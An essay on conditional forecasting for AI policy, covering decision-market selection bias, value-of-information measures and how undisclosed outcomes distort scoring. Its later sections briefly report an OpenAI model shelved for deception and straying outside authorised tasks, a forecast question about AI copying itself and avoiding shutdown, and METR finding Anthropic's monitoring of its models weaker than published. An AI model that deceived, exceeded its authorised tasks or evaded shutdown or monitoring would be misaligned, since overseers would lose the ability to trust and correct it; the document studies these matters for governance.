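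The law's effect is the difference between the chance of harm if Congress always passed it and the chance if Congress never did. If Congress always passed it, the chance of harm would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 8%, or 14.4%. If Congress never passed it, the chance would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%. The law therefore lowers the risk by 3.6 points, even though the forecast conditional on the law passing is 13 points higher than the forecast conditional on it not passing.

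FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* includes a conditional forecast from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage. The model gave a 62% chance of such a disaster if Congress passed a pause on frontier training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance, and reasoned that a Republican Congress would pass one so quickly only after a severe shock, which would also make a costly disaster more likely. It didn't think the pause itself would cause disasters.

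The 62% figure is valid as a conditional forecast. An insurer that learned Congress had passed a pause should raise its estimate of AI losses, because the news would suggest that something alarming had happened. But the figure would badly mislead a senator deciding how to vote, because it doesn't isolate the effect of the pause itself.

### The debate over decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional markets to inform their decisions. He later called the application of this idea to government *futarchy*. Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, show how to calculate a conditional probability from traders' prices. In the example above, a contract paying $1 if the law passes would be worth 20 cents, and one paying $1 if the law passes and harm follows would be worth 5.4 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a 27%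 probability of harm if the law passes. The decision maker would compare this with the probability of harm without the law and choose the option with the lower probability.

Here that would mean rejecting a helpful law. Hanson's slides already listed "decision selection bias" as a problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, used an election to show that the bias could lead a society run by such markets to a wrong decision. In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. In such studies, people with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they also tend to be richer and thinner, so the vitamin itself may do little.

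Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that promising to do whatever the market favours doesn't avoid the problem, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. If traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they should pay far more than 59 cents for it. They profit if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and the organisers flip coin A and refund them.

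Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders did bid coin B well above coin A before coin B's nature was revealed, though the prices were right by the close. Dynomight then described a version that ends at a random time, in which the bias would last until the decision.

Conditional forecasts can be biased in a policy's favor. If Congress will learn more about a bill's effects before voting, and will pass it only if the news is good, forecasts conditional on passage will make the bill look better than current evidence suggests.

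In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices would be badly biased in both coin examples. He says the bias arises when new information appears after traders set prices but before someone makes the decision. To avoid this, he advises organisers to let people who know what the decision maker knows trade, and to announce the moment of decision just before it comes. If the timing is open, they can split the choice into a series of dated decisions, each with "wait" as an option.

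Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't remove the bias if the market cancels all bets below some price. Two traders may agree about what will happen if their bets stand but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. They will pay the same price under any payout rule, so their disagreement can't affect the price. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat them as one piece of observational evidence.

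Hanson and Dynomight disagree mostly about how often an organisation can avoid learning new information between the forecast and the decision. Hanson's view is more convincing for a company board that sets a date and votes, and Dynomight's for Congress, which spends months learning things the forecasters didn't know.

A market that controls a decision also gives traders a reason to influence that decision. *Carroll Mechanisms (2026)* cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by making a worse option win. An advisory market on legislation is less exposed to manipulation, but a company with a lot to lose from a bill could still move the price cheaply if few people were trading.

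### Which remedies could work for legislation

The most practical remedy is to include the common cause in the condition. The question writer then asks for the probability of harm in four cases: with and without the law after an incident, and with and without the law when there has been no incident. In the invented example, the answers would be 40%, 50%, 8% and 10%, so harm would be less likely with the law whether or not there had been an incident. However, only one of the four forecasts would be scored, and an incident followed by a law would occur just 12% of the time. The remedy also works only for causes the writer thought of. A change of party control in Congress could affect both the law and the harm, and adding that would double the number of cases to eight.

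In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander suggests dealing with causes that nobody has listed by asking people today to predict what the conditional forecasts will be on the eve of the decision. By then, everyone will know whether the incident happened. In the invented example, the forecast for harm will be 40% or 8% with the law, for an average of 14.4%, and 50% or 10% without it, for an average of 18%. The difference between those averages is the law's true effect. Alexander admits that causes still hidden on the eve of the decision would leave some bias.

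Legislation is harder to handle because most bills never reach a final vote. If the predictions counted only when Congress scheduled a vote, the bias would return, because an incident makes a vote more likely. The writer could instead choose a calendar date, such as 1 September, but Congress might pass the law in December because of something that happened in October.

Choosing at random removes the bias more thoroughly. *Securities Based Decision Markets (2021)* explains that always picking the top-rated option can fail to reward honest forecasts, whatever the scoring formula, but picking at random can reward them if every option has some chance of being chosen. *Replication Markets (2020)* describes a practical case in which people bet on whether scientific findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. Each study has the same 5% chance of being repeated, so the organisers multiply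 the payoffs by 20 when one is, to make up for the bets that never pay.

Legislatures are unlikely to pass national laws by lottery. In *Decision Selection Bias* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests a less disruptive option, randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise be approved, but a president who vetoed one bill in twenty at random would also be unpopular. In response to a reader's question about that post, bets would probably have to count only when the decision was random, because ordinary rejections would otherwise still distort the price. Agencies have more room to use lotteries. A regulator that could inspect only some companies each year might choose them at random, and forecasters could then predict the results with and without an inspection. But there are so few frontier developers that it would take many years to learn much this way.

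Forecasters can fix the moment of decision for one part of lawmaking, the governor's decision whether to sign a bill. FutureSearch finds that conditional forecasts usually go wrong when a case lacks one of four features: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the relevant background, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. A bill in committee has none of these features, and FutureSearch acknowledges that its method doesn't solve the problem in its own example about a pause. But a bill on a governor's desk has a single decider and a legal deadline, and a signature is hard to undo. Forecasts made the day before the decision would leave little time for a new incident to affect both the signature and the harm. The governor might still know something the forecasters don't. Hanson would address this by letting the governor's staff trade, but the rules Polymarket adopted in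 March 2026 against trading on confidential information would forbid it.

Forecasters can also estimate a policy's effect directly, instead of leaving it to be inferred from pairs of conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how much each of six policies would change economic growth and the share of people in the workforce. A legislator could ask the same about an AI bill and get estimates of the effect itself. Nobody could score those estimates, because we can observe what happens with the bill or without it, but not both. The same people's forecasts of harm after an incident, with and without a law, could be scored whenever their conditions came true. A poor record on those forecasts would be a reason to distrust their estimates of the bill's effect.

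## Choosing conditions that carry information

The easiest conditions to check in a conditional forecast are often the least informative. Anyone can confirm that a Senate committee held a hearing on AI, but senators hold such hearings whether or not a law is coming. Proof that a developer had hidden a dangerous model from regulators would be much more informative, but it's unlikely to emerge, so a forecast conditional on it would almost certainly be void.

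The test of a good indicator that Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, proposes has two parts: the indicator should nearly always appear when the important event has happened or is near, and almost never otherwise. If E is the important event and Y is the indicator, then

P(Y if E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y if not E) ≈ 1

An indicator can fail because people game it, as when a company publishes a safety framework that commits it to nothing. An indicator can also fail because it depends on something irrelevant, such as whether a target becomes a symbol that people compete to reach.

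Suppose the important event is a federal law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. Committee approval of such a bill is a good indicator, because bills usually go through committee before Congress passes them and most bills never get committee approval. It isn't a perfect indicator, since Congress sometimes adds a measure to the annual defence bill without a separate committee vote. A hearing is a poor indicator because, although one would come before almost any testing law, most hearings lead to no law.

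### Value of information

Few real indicators come close to passing both halves of Dafoe's test, so forecasters need a way to rank imperfect ones. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the *value of information*, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to shift their belief about another. Let *p* be the current probability of the important event, and let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be its probability if the indicator C does or doesn't appear. Then

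Value of information = P(C) × D(*p*₁, *p*) + P(not C) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

In an invented example, a binding federal testing law has a 30% chance. Committee approval is 40% likely and would raise that chance to 60%, while a failure to approve the bill would lower it to 10%. The two shifts are

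D(0.6, 0.3) = 0.6 ln(0.6 ÷ 0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 0.7) = 0.1920

D(0.1, 0.3) = 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7) = 0.1163

and the value of information is 0.4 × 0.1920 + 0.6 × 0.1163 = 0.1466. This is also the improvement in log score that the forecaster can expect on the question about the law if they wait for the committee's decision before answering.

The raw number means little alone, so the institute divides it by the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the law will pass. That maximum is −*p* ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), or 0.6109 when *p* is 30%. Committee approval is therefore worth 24% of the maximum. The table compares it with two other invented events.

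| Event | Chance it happens | Chance of a law if it does | Chance of a law if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing | 95% | 31% | 11% | 1% |
| Committee approval | 40% | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| AI disaster | 2% | 90% | 29% | 3% |

The disaster would change the forecast far more than committee approval would, but it probably won't happen, and we would learn almost nothing from its absence. It fails the first half of Dafoe's test because it would come before only 6% of the laws, compared with 80% for committee approval.

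Small changes in the forecaster's guesses can change the result a lot. If committee approval would raise the chance of a law to only 40%, and the overall chance stayed at 30%, the value of committee approval as a condition would fall from 24% of the maximum to under 3%.

The measure also doesn't account for how much warning an indicator gives. Final passage by both chambers would score higher than committee approval, but a company that waited for it would have little time to prepare. Forecasters should first decide when they need the answer, then compare only the events that will be settled by then.

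### Conditional trees

A *conditional tree* is a diagram of the events that might come before an outcome, showing how likely each is and how much it would change the outcome's probability. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether building such trees leads to better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, usually with a deadline of 2030, 2050 or 2070, that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate a lot.

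The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters spent about a minute on each, then about twenty minutes on each question in a shortlist. They also rated some of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in forty). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

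The best near-term question, which scored 3.55% of the maximum, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of some important part of life by 2030, for example by keeping 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best popular question, whether OpenAI would announce a solution to the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%. A popular question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%.

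The comparison probably makes the interview method look better than it is. Most of the interview questions had already passed a first round of rating, partly by the same forecasters, whereas the researchers picked the popular questions mainly for their number of users. With only eight raters, one person can also change an average a lot, and McCaslin and colleagues note that the best near-term question benefited from one very favourable opinion.

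A bigger problem is that the forecasters judged what was informative. They said how much they expected to change their minds, and nobody can check before 2100 whether those changes would bring them closer to the truth. Many also gave inconsistent answers at first, implying that two events together were more likely than one of them alone. The researchers suggest surveying people again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they update as they said they would. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposes testing how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgments of a question's value. That would reward careful thought, but it could miss a mistake that the whole group shares.

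These problems would be smaller for a question about legislation. If forecasters rated indicators of whether Congress would pass a testing law by the end of 2028, they would learn from the outcome within a few years which indicators had deserved attention. They would still need many such cases to judge the method.

McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events instead of duller, likelier ones, and they sometimes changed the wording to make an event more probable. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated parts of the shortlist. They judged the questions for 2050 to 2070 to be more informative than those for 2030, at 5.9% of the maximum against 0.6%, which fits the trade-off between a strong signal and an early one.

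In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot", an alarming incident that falls short of catastrophe. Their figures are conditional forecasts, so they reflect what the incident would reveal about AI as well as its effects. One reader of the summary found the result surprising because such an incident might frighten governments into reducing the risk.

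### Finding what two people disagree about

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before, because the answer may move both in the same direction. The *value of discrimination* measures how much closer together the answer should bring them:

Value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement once they know the answer

If the result is negative, the answer will probably drive them further apart.

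Suppose Ana gives the testing law a 50% chance and Ben gives it 10%. Ana thinks committee approval is 60% likely, and would give the law a 70% chance with approval and 20% without it. Ben thinks approval is 20% likely, and would give the law a 40% chance with approval and 2.5% without it. The gap between them, now 40 points, would shrink to 30 if the committee approved the bill and 17.5 if it didn't. The institute weights the two cases using a compromise probability of approval (from the geometric mean of Ana's and Ben's odds), which is about 38% here, so the expected gap is about 22 points. The institute measures gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than percentage points, and on that scale the committee's decision should remove about 56% of the disagreement.

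Real disagreements about AI have been much harder to narrow. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an *adversarial collaboration* from April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were worried about AI, and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and proposing questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments' growing interest in AI, not to the sceptics' arguments.

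The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

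One reason the effect is small is that someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% probability can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if a single question could remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. It didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising answers together, which might have changed their forecasts more than one answer did.

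The table shows the median answers for some of the questions about governance and expert opinion.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried group | Chance: sceptics | Share of maximum value: worried group | Share of maximum value: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| The US and China join an international AI safety body | 25% | 15% | 0.71% | 0.03% |
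| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 0.27% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |

The two groups were 70 points apart on whether the US would require testing, yet the answer would not change the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. People can therefore disagree sharply on a question that doesn't explain their larger disagreement. This doesn't show that testing laws are useless. Participants spent at most ten minutes on the question, and even a token requirement would have counted. Some may also have thought that the bad news that led Congress to pass a law would cancel out the law's benefit.

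For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like its own members would change their minds. A survey could easily answer that question but wouldn't show what had persuaded them, so the question is little help to someone deciding which events to watch.

An event can matter for planning even if its value of information is low. The median worried participant would cut their estimate of a catastrophe from 25% to 9% after an enforced pause, but gave the pause only a 5% chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately, as "green flags" if they would lower the estimate and "red flags" if they would raise it. A regulator could use the red flags to decide in advance what would justify an emergency meeting.

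### Breaking a scenario into trends

Some questions are about a whole scenario, which no single event can confirm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built a method for such questions in its Foretell forecasting project. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) described three scenarios for 2025, which differed in how tense US-China relations were and how well the AI industry was doing. In one, globalisation had broken down and countries increasingly kept AI development within their borders.

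The researchers broke each scenario into predictors, which are nearer-term developments that would point towards it, and chose at least one measurable trend for each predictor. Then they asked the crowd to forecast the trends. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) gives the level of trade between the US and China and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants as examples. CSET also used the method where experts disagreed about the future of the department's relationship with Silicon Valley.

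An advantage of trends is that forecasters can compare the crowd's prediction with a projection from past data. If the crowd expects trade to fall well below its projected level, that may be an early sign of the scenario in which globalisation breaks down. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reports that the crowd's average error on the first 16 trends to resolve was 0.34 on a standardised scale, against 0.56 for the projections. But the crowd did better on only half of the trends, so its average error was lower because it beat the projections by more on those trends than it lost by on the others.

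This result shows that a crowd can sometimes foresee a break in a trend, but it doesn't test whether the trends indicate which scenario is coming. A recession could reduce trade between the US and China even if relations between the two governments were improving. The analysts still have to use their judgment to choose trends, and they could check their choices with Dafoe's test or the value of information.

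Analysts could use the same method for a scenario in which, by 2030, the US government decides which frontier models companies may release. One predictor would be that officials have enough staff to test the models, and the budget of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a convenient measure. But that budget could also grow because Congress wanted more tests of Chinese models. Before anyone makes a forecast, the analysts should write down the budget they would expect if the scenario happens and if it doesn't. If the two figures are about the same, they need a different measure.

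## Outcomes that are never published

Forecasters can't use an indicator if nobody outside the organization learns of it. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against helping people make biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders found out in August 2026, when Anthropic described the eleven-month gap in a risk report. Suppose somebody had asked in early 2025 whether any frontier developer would leave a major safeguard off for at least a month that year. At the deadline, the resolver would have found no evidence and recorded No, and forecasters who had correctly expected a lapse would have scored badly.

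Resolvers normally assume that an event didn't happen unless they find evidence that it did. This is safe for statutes, because Congress doesn't pass them in secret, but much less safe when the only people who know the answer have reasons not to disclose it.

### What can stay hidden

Governments and companies can hide an act, the standard that decides whom a rule covers, whether anyone complied with a rule, or the terms of an agreement, and they hid each of these in 2026.

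| What is hidden | Example | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act | The US government reportedly asks OpenAI to stagger a release | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to trusted partners | The request, and what would have followed a refusal |
| A standard | The threshold in the June executive order | The text of the order | Which models are above the threshold |
| Compliance | Anthropic's monitoring of its own models | A redacted risk report | The examples that Anthropic withheld |
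| The terms of an agreement | A US-China understanding on military AI | Officials' descriptions | An agreed text |

Informal pressure may produce no document, and its visible result often has another explanation. Press reports attributed OpenAI's limited release in June to a government request. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that OpenAI introduced a "staged release" in 2019, when it worried that people would use GPT-2 for disinformation. A limited release is therefore weak evidence of pressure. Failed requests are even harder to detect. The public knows that officials tried to get Anthropic to pause a release that month because one of them told Axios. If a company had quietly agreed to delay an unannounced model, the public might have noticed nothing.

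The June executive order provides for voluntary previews of "covered" models, but the threshold that determines which models are covered is classified. Even a complete list of the year's releases therefore wouldn't settle the question "Will any company release a covered model in 2027 without first offering it to the government?" If a company releases a powerful model without mentioning a preview, the model may have been below the threshold, the company may have declined to take part, or it may have taken part without saying so. Officials could also raise the threshold in secret, and fewer companies would then take part even if none had become less cooperative.

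RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published powers to request information and evaluate models. The European rules have gaps too. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, but people can at least argue about the phrase because it is published. There are also reasons to keep a threshold secret. If it describes how well a model must hack to be covered, publishing it might tell foreign governments what American officials fear most, and companies could train their models to stay just below it.

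Secret terms make forecasts hard to score even when both sides announce an agreement. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that some "joint guardrails" on AI were needed but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported a more specific claim by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

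A question that accepted a cabinet member's account would probably have resolved Yes, and one that required a joint text would have resolved No. Either rule would be defensible if the question writer had chosen it beforehand. A follow-up question on whether either country had broken the agreement would be much harder to write, because "involved" might mean that an officer approves every strike, or that officers set the rules in advance and let the software choose targets. Without a text, each government can say that its own practice complies.

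### Whether a company kept its word

Outsiders have examined compliance more closely than any other hidden outcome, because some companies let evaluators see unpublished material. The evaluators still have to work with whatever claims the companies make. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) complains that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could "cleanly" verify or falsify.

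*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR, is based on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

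A forecaster who had read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of how the monitoring failed could help somebody evade it. But that reason is strongest for the most revealing failures, so even redactions made honestly for security can make the monitoring look better to the public than it is.

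The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much is hidden. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review or redact any part of it, and it redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its readers were missing more of the evidence partly because METR had seen more. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

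Someone might easily have asked in advance, "Will Anthropic's August report put the speed-up of its research from AI at a factor of two or more?" The redacted material bears on that question. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a substantial speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

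Based on the public wording, the question would have resolved No. A forecast of 45% would have received a Brier score of 0.2025, and a forecast of 5% would have received 0.0025. Nothing in the public record would have suggested how close the call was. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

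It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a company's own warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for automating AI research among the changes since the previous report. A question about whether a model had crossed "Anthropic's threshold" would need to specify which version, and someone would still have to judge evidence that the public can't see.

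The press sometimes reports outcomes that would otherwise go unpublished. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

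Without that story, outsiders would have seen only GPT-6.2 Astra's arrival in November and a gap in the version numbers before it. That is very weak evidence that a model was withheld, because companies skip version numbers for many reasons. The story would settle a question about whether OpenAI withheld a model after safety tests in 2026, but judging whether OpenAI applies its standards consistently would also require knowing how its released models performed on the same tests.

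### A question about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who can appoint members of the company's board, and its purpose is to protect the company's public mission from commercial pressure. A proposed forecast question with a deadline of the end of 2025 tried to measure whether the trust was really independent. It would resolve Yes only if two things were true:

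- The trust had appointed as many directors as it was allowed to, two of them with technical expertise in AI safety or security, including at least one in safety.
- There were no credible reports, for example from whistleblowers, that Anthropic's employees did not know when the board could and should fire the chief executive over safety or the public interest.

The first requirement is mostly sound because companies usually announce their directors, although people might disagree about who counts as an expert. The second is less reliable because it counts the absence of a report as a good outcome. There would be no report if employees knew the rules, but also if they didn't know them and nobody asked, or if they were afraid to talk to a journalist. Employees who had never heard of the rules might not realise they had anything to report.

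The absence of a report would be weak evidence that employees are informed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance they are uninformed, and that a credible report has a 10% chance of appearing within a year if they are and no chance if they aren't. There will then be no report 95% of the time. After a year without one, the chance that employees are uninformed is 45 ÷ 95, or 47%, so the second requirement would have passed on evidence that moved the estimate by three percentage points.

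The question also doesn't specify how many employees must be unaware of how the board works. In a large company, some new recruit probably couldn't explain it, and a story quoting that person might turn a Yes into a No. A report published in March 2026 about conditions in 2025 would come too late to count. The question's author did call it modest and invite improvements. A credible report would have been real evidence of a problem, but it was a mistake to treat the lack of one as nearly equally strong evidence that there was no problem.

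A companion question had a hidden condition as well as a hidden outcome. It asked whether a company would break a material safety commitment by the end of 2027. The question applied only if Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI had developed a model by the end of 2026 that would, "if tested", meet OpenAI's "critical" threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If nobody runs the test, the resolver can't tell whether to score the forecasts or void them.

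Breaches would be just as hard to establish. Anthropic committed to securing its models' weights so that attackers without government backing were "unlikely" to steal them. Under the proposed rules, Anthropic would break this commitment only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought theft was not unlikely and then did nothing about it. The resolver would therefore need evidence of what those leaders privately believed. The rules deliberately use the most lenient reading of every commitment, which protects companies from unfair accusations but makes a No even less informative.

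### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose, for illustration, that an event has a 50% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 40% chance of becoming public before the deadline. If it doesn't happen, nobody reports that it did. Out of 100 such cases, the resolver would record the following:

| | Recorded as Yes | Recorded as No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0 | 50 | 50 |
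| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If an event has a 50% chance of happening but only a 20% chance of being recorded as a Yes, a forecaster who says 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. One who says 50% gets a worse 0.25 whatever is recorded. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards forecasters for stating the chance of a recorded Yes, which depends on disclosure. A reader who takes 20% as the chance of the event itself will badly underestimate it.

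The record also misleads people afterwards. Of the 80 cases recorded as No, the event happened in 30, so after a recorded No there is still a 37.5% chance that it happened. In general, if the event has probability *p* and becomes public with probability *d* when it happens, then

P(recorded Yes) = *p* × *d*

P(happened if recorded No) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

The value of silence as evidence depends almost entirely on *d*. For an event with a 50% chance, the formulas give:

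| Chance of becoming public if it happens | Recorded as Yes | Chance it happened, after a recorded No |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% |
| 40% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |

Silence can therefore be good evidence that an event didn't happen, if the event would be hard to hide. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. This argument from silence is reasonable because the model had already been released, and a customer who had used it to automate an entire field of research would have had difficulty keeping that secret.

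The same review found that Anthropic had made the opposite mistake when summarising a survey of its staff, counting one missing response as a negative one. This mattered more than it would have in a large poll, because the sample was small enough for METR to list its size among the survey's weaknesses.

Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. One forecaster might think that companies break a certain kind of promise 80% of the time and that a quarter of the breaches become public. Another might think that they break it 20% of the time and that every breach becomes public. After a recorded No, the first should still believe there is a 75% chance of a breach, while the second should be certain there wasn't one. But both will give a recorded Yes a 20% chance, so they will get identical scores however many questions they answer, and the scores can't show which of them understands the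 companies better.

### Why the more open company can look worse

The chance of disclosure differs between companies, so a public record can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one company has ten safeguard failures in a year and publishes six of them, while another has twenty and publishes four. A forecaster who used the published counts as base rates would expect the safer company to have more failures the next year. That forecast would tend to score well if the question counted only published failures.

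Anthropic's August report shows how this could happen. In it, the company disclosed the gap in its biological filters and an internal model that it had no plans to release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further problems from the same document, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources, and credits Anthropic with publishing alarming things that it didn't have to. The report led to unflattering headlines about the company. A rival with the same failures could have avoided such coverage by publishing nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether any rival had the same failures, so the headlines can't support a comparison. Anthropic doesn't disclose everything either, since it withheld information about its monitoring.

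A company that makes more commitments has more it can violate, so a developer can lower its chance of being caught in a violation by committing to less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main safety policy, with nothing binding about how it uses models internally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The question "Will Anthropic break its own framework?" now has two possible meanings, and a breach of the stricter document might not be a breach of the other.

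Laws also affect the chance that a failure is disclosed. Under American state laws and the EU's AI Act, incident reports mostly go to officials, so regulators may be able to compare companies fairly while outsiders can't. A law that forces publication, as Illinois's audit requirement should from 2028, could sharply raise the number of known problems even if companies behave no differently. If a company has ten failures a year and a new law raises the share made public from 20% to 60%, the public count will rise from two to six. A forecast based on the earlier count would be far too low, and a politician might wrongly conclude that the law had made things worse.

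### People who already know the answer

Some people can forecast a hidden outcome with near certainty because they work where it happened. OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report described in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The financial data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on when OpenAI would release its Sora and GPT-5 models. Thirteen new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser before it came out in 2025.

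In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had allegedly made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on the company's unpublished list of the year's most searched-for people. The charges include wire fraud, money laundering and violating the law that governs commodities trading (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). Google said the engineer had found the material with a tool available to all its employees. Trading on confidential information can therefore lead to serious charges even when many employees have access to it.

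The argument for letting insiders trade is that their bets move prices towards the truth. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the site in 2025 because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Someone preparing for a new AI model would benefit from a price that reflected what the model's developers knew, even without learning who had traded. The argument has some force for governance questions, because so little information about them comes out by other routes.

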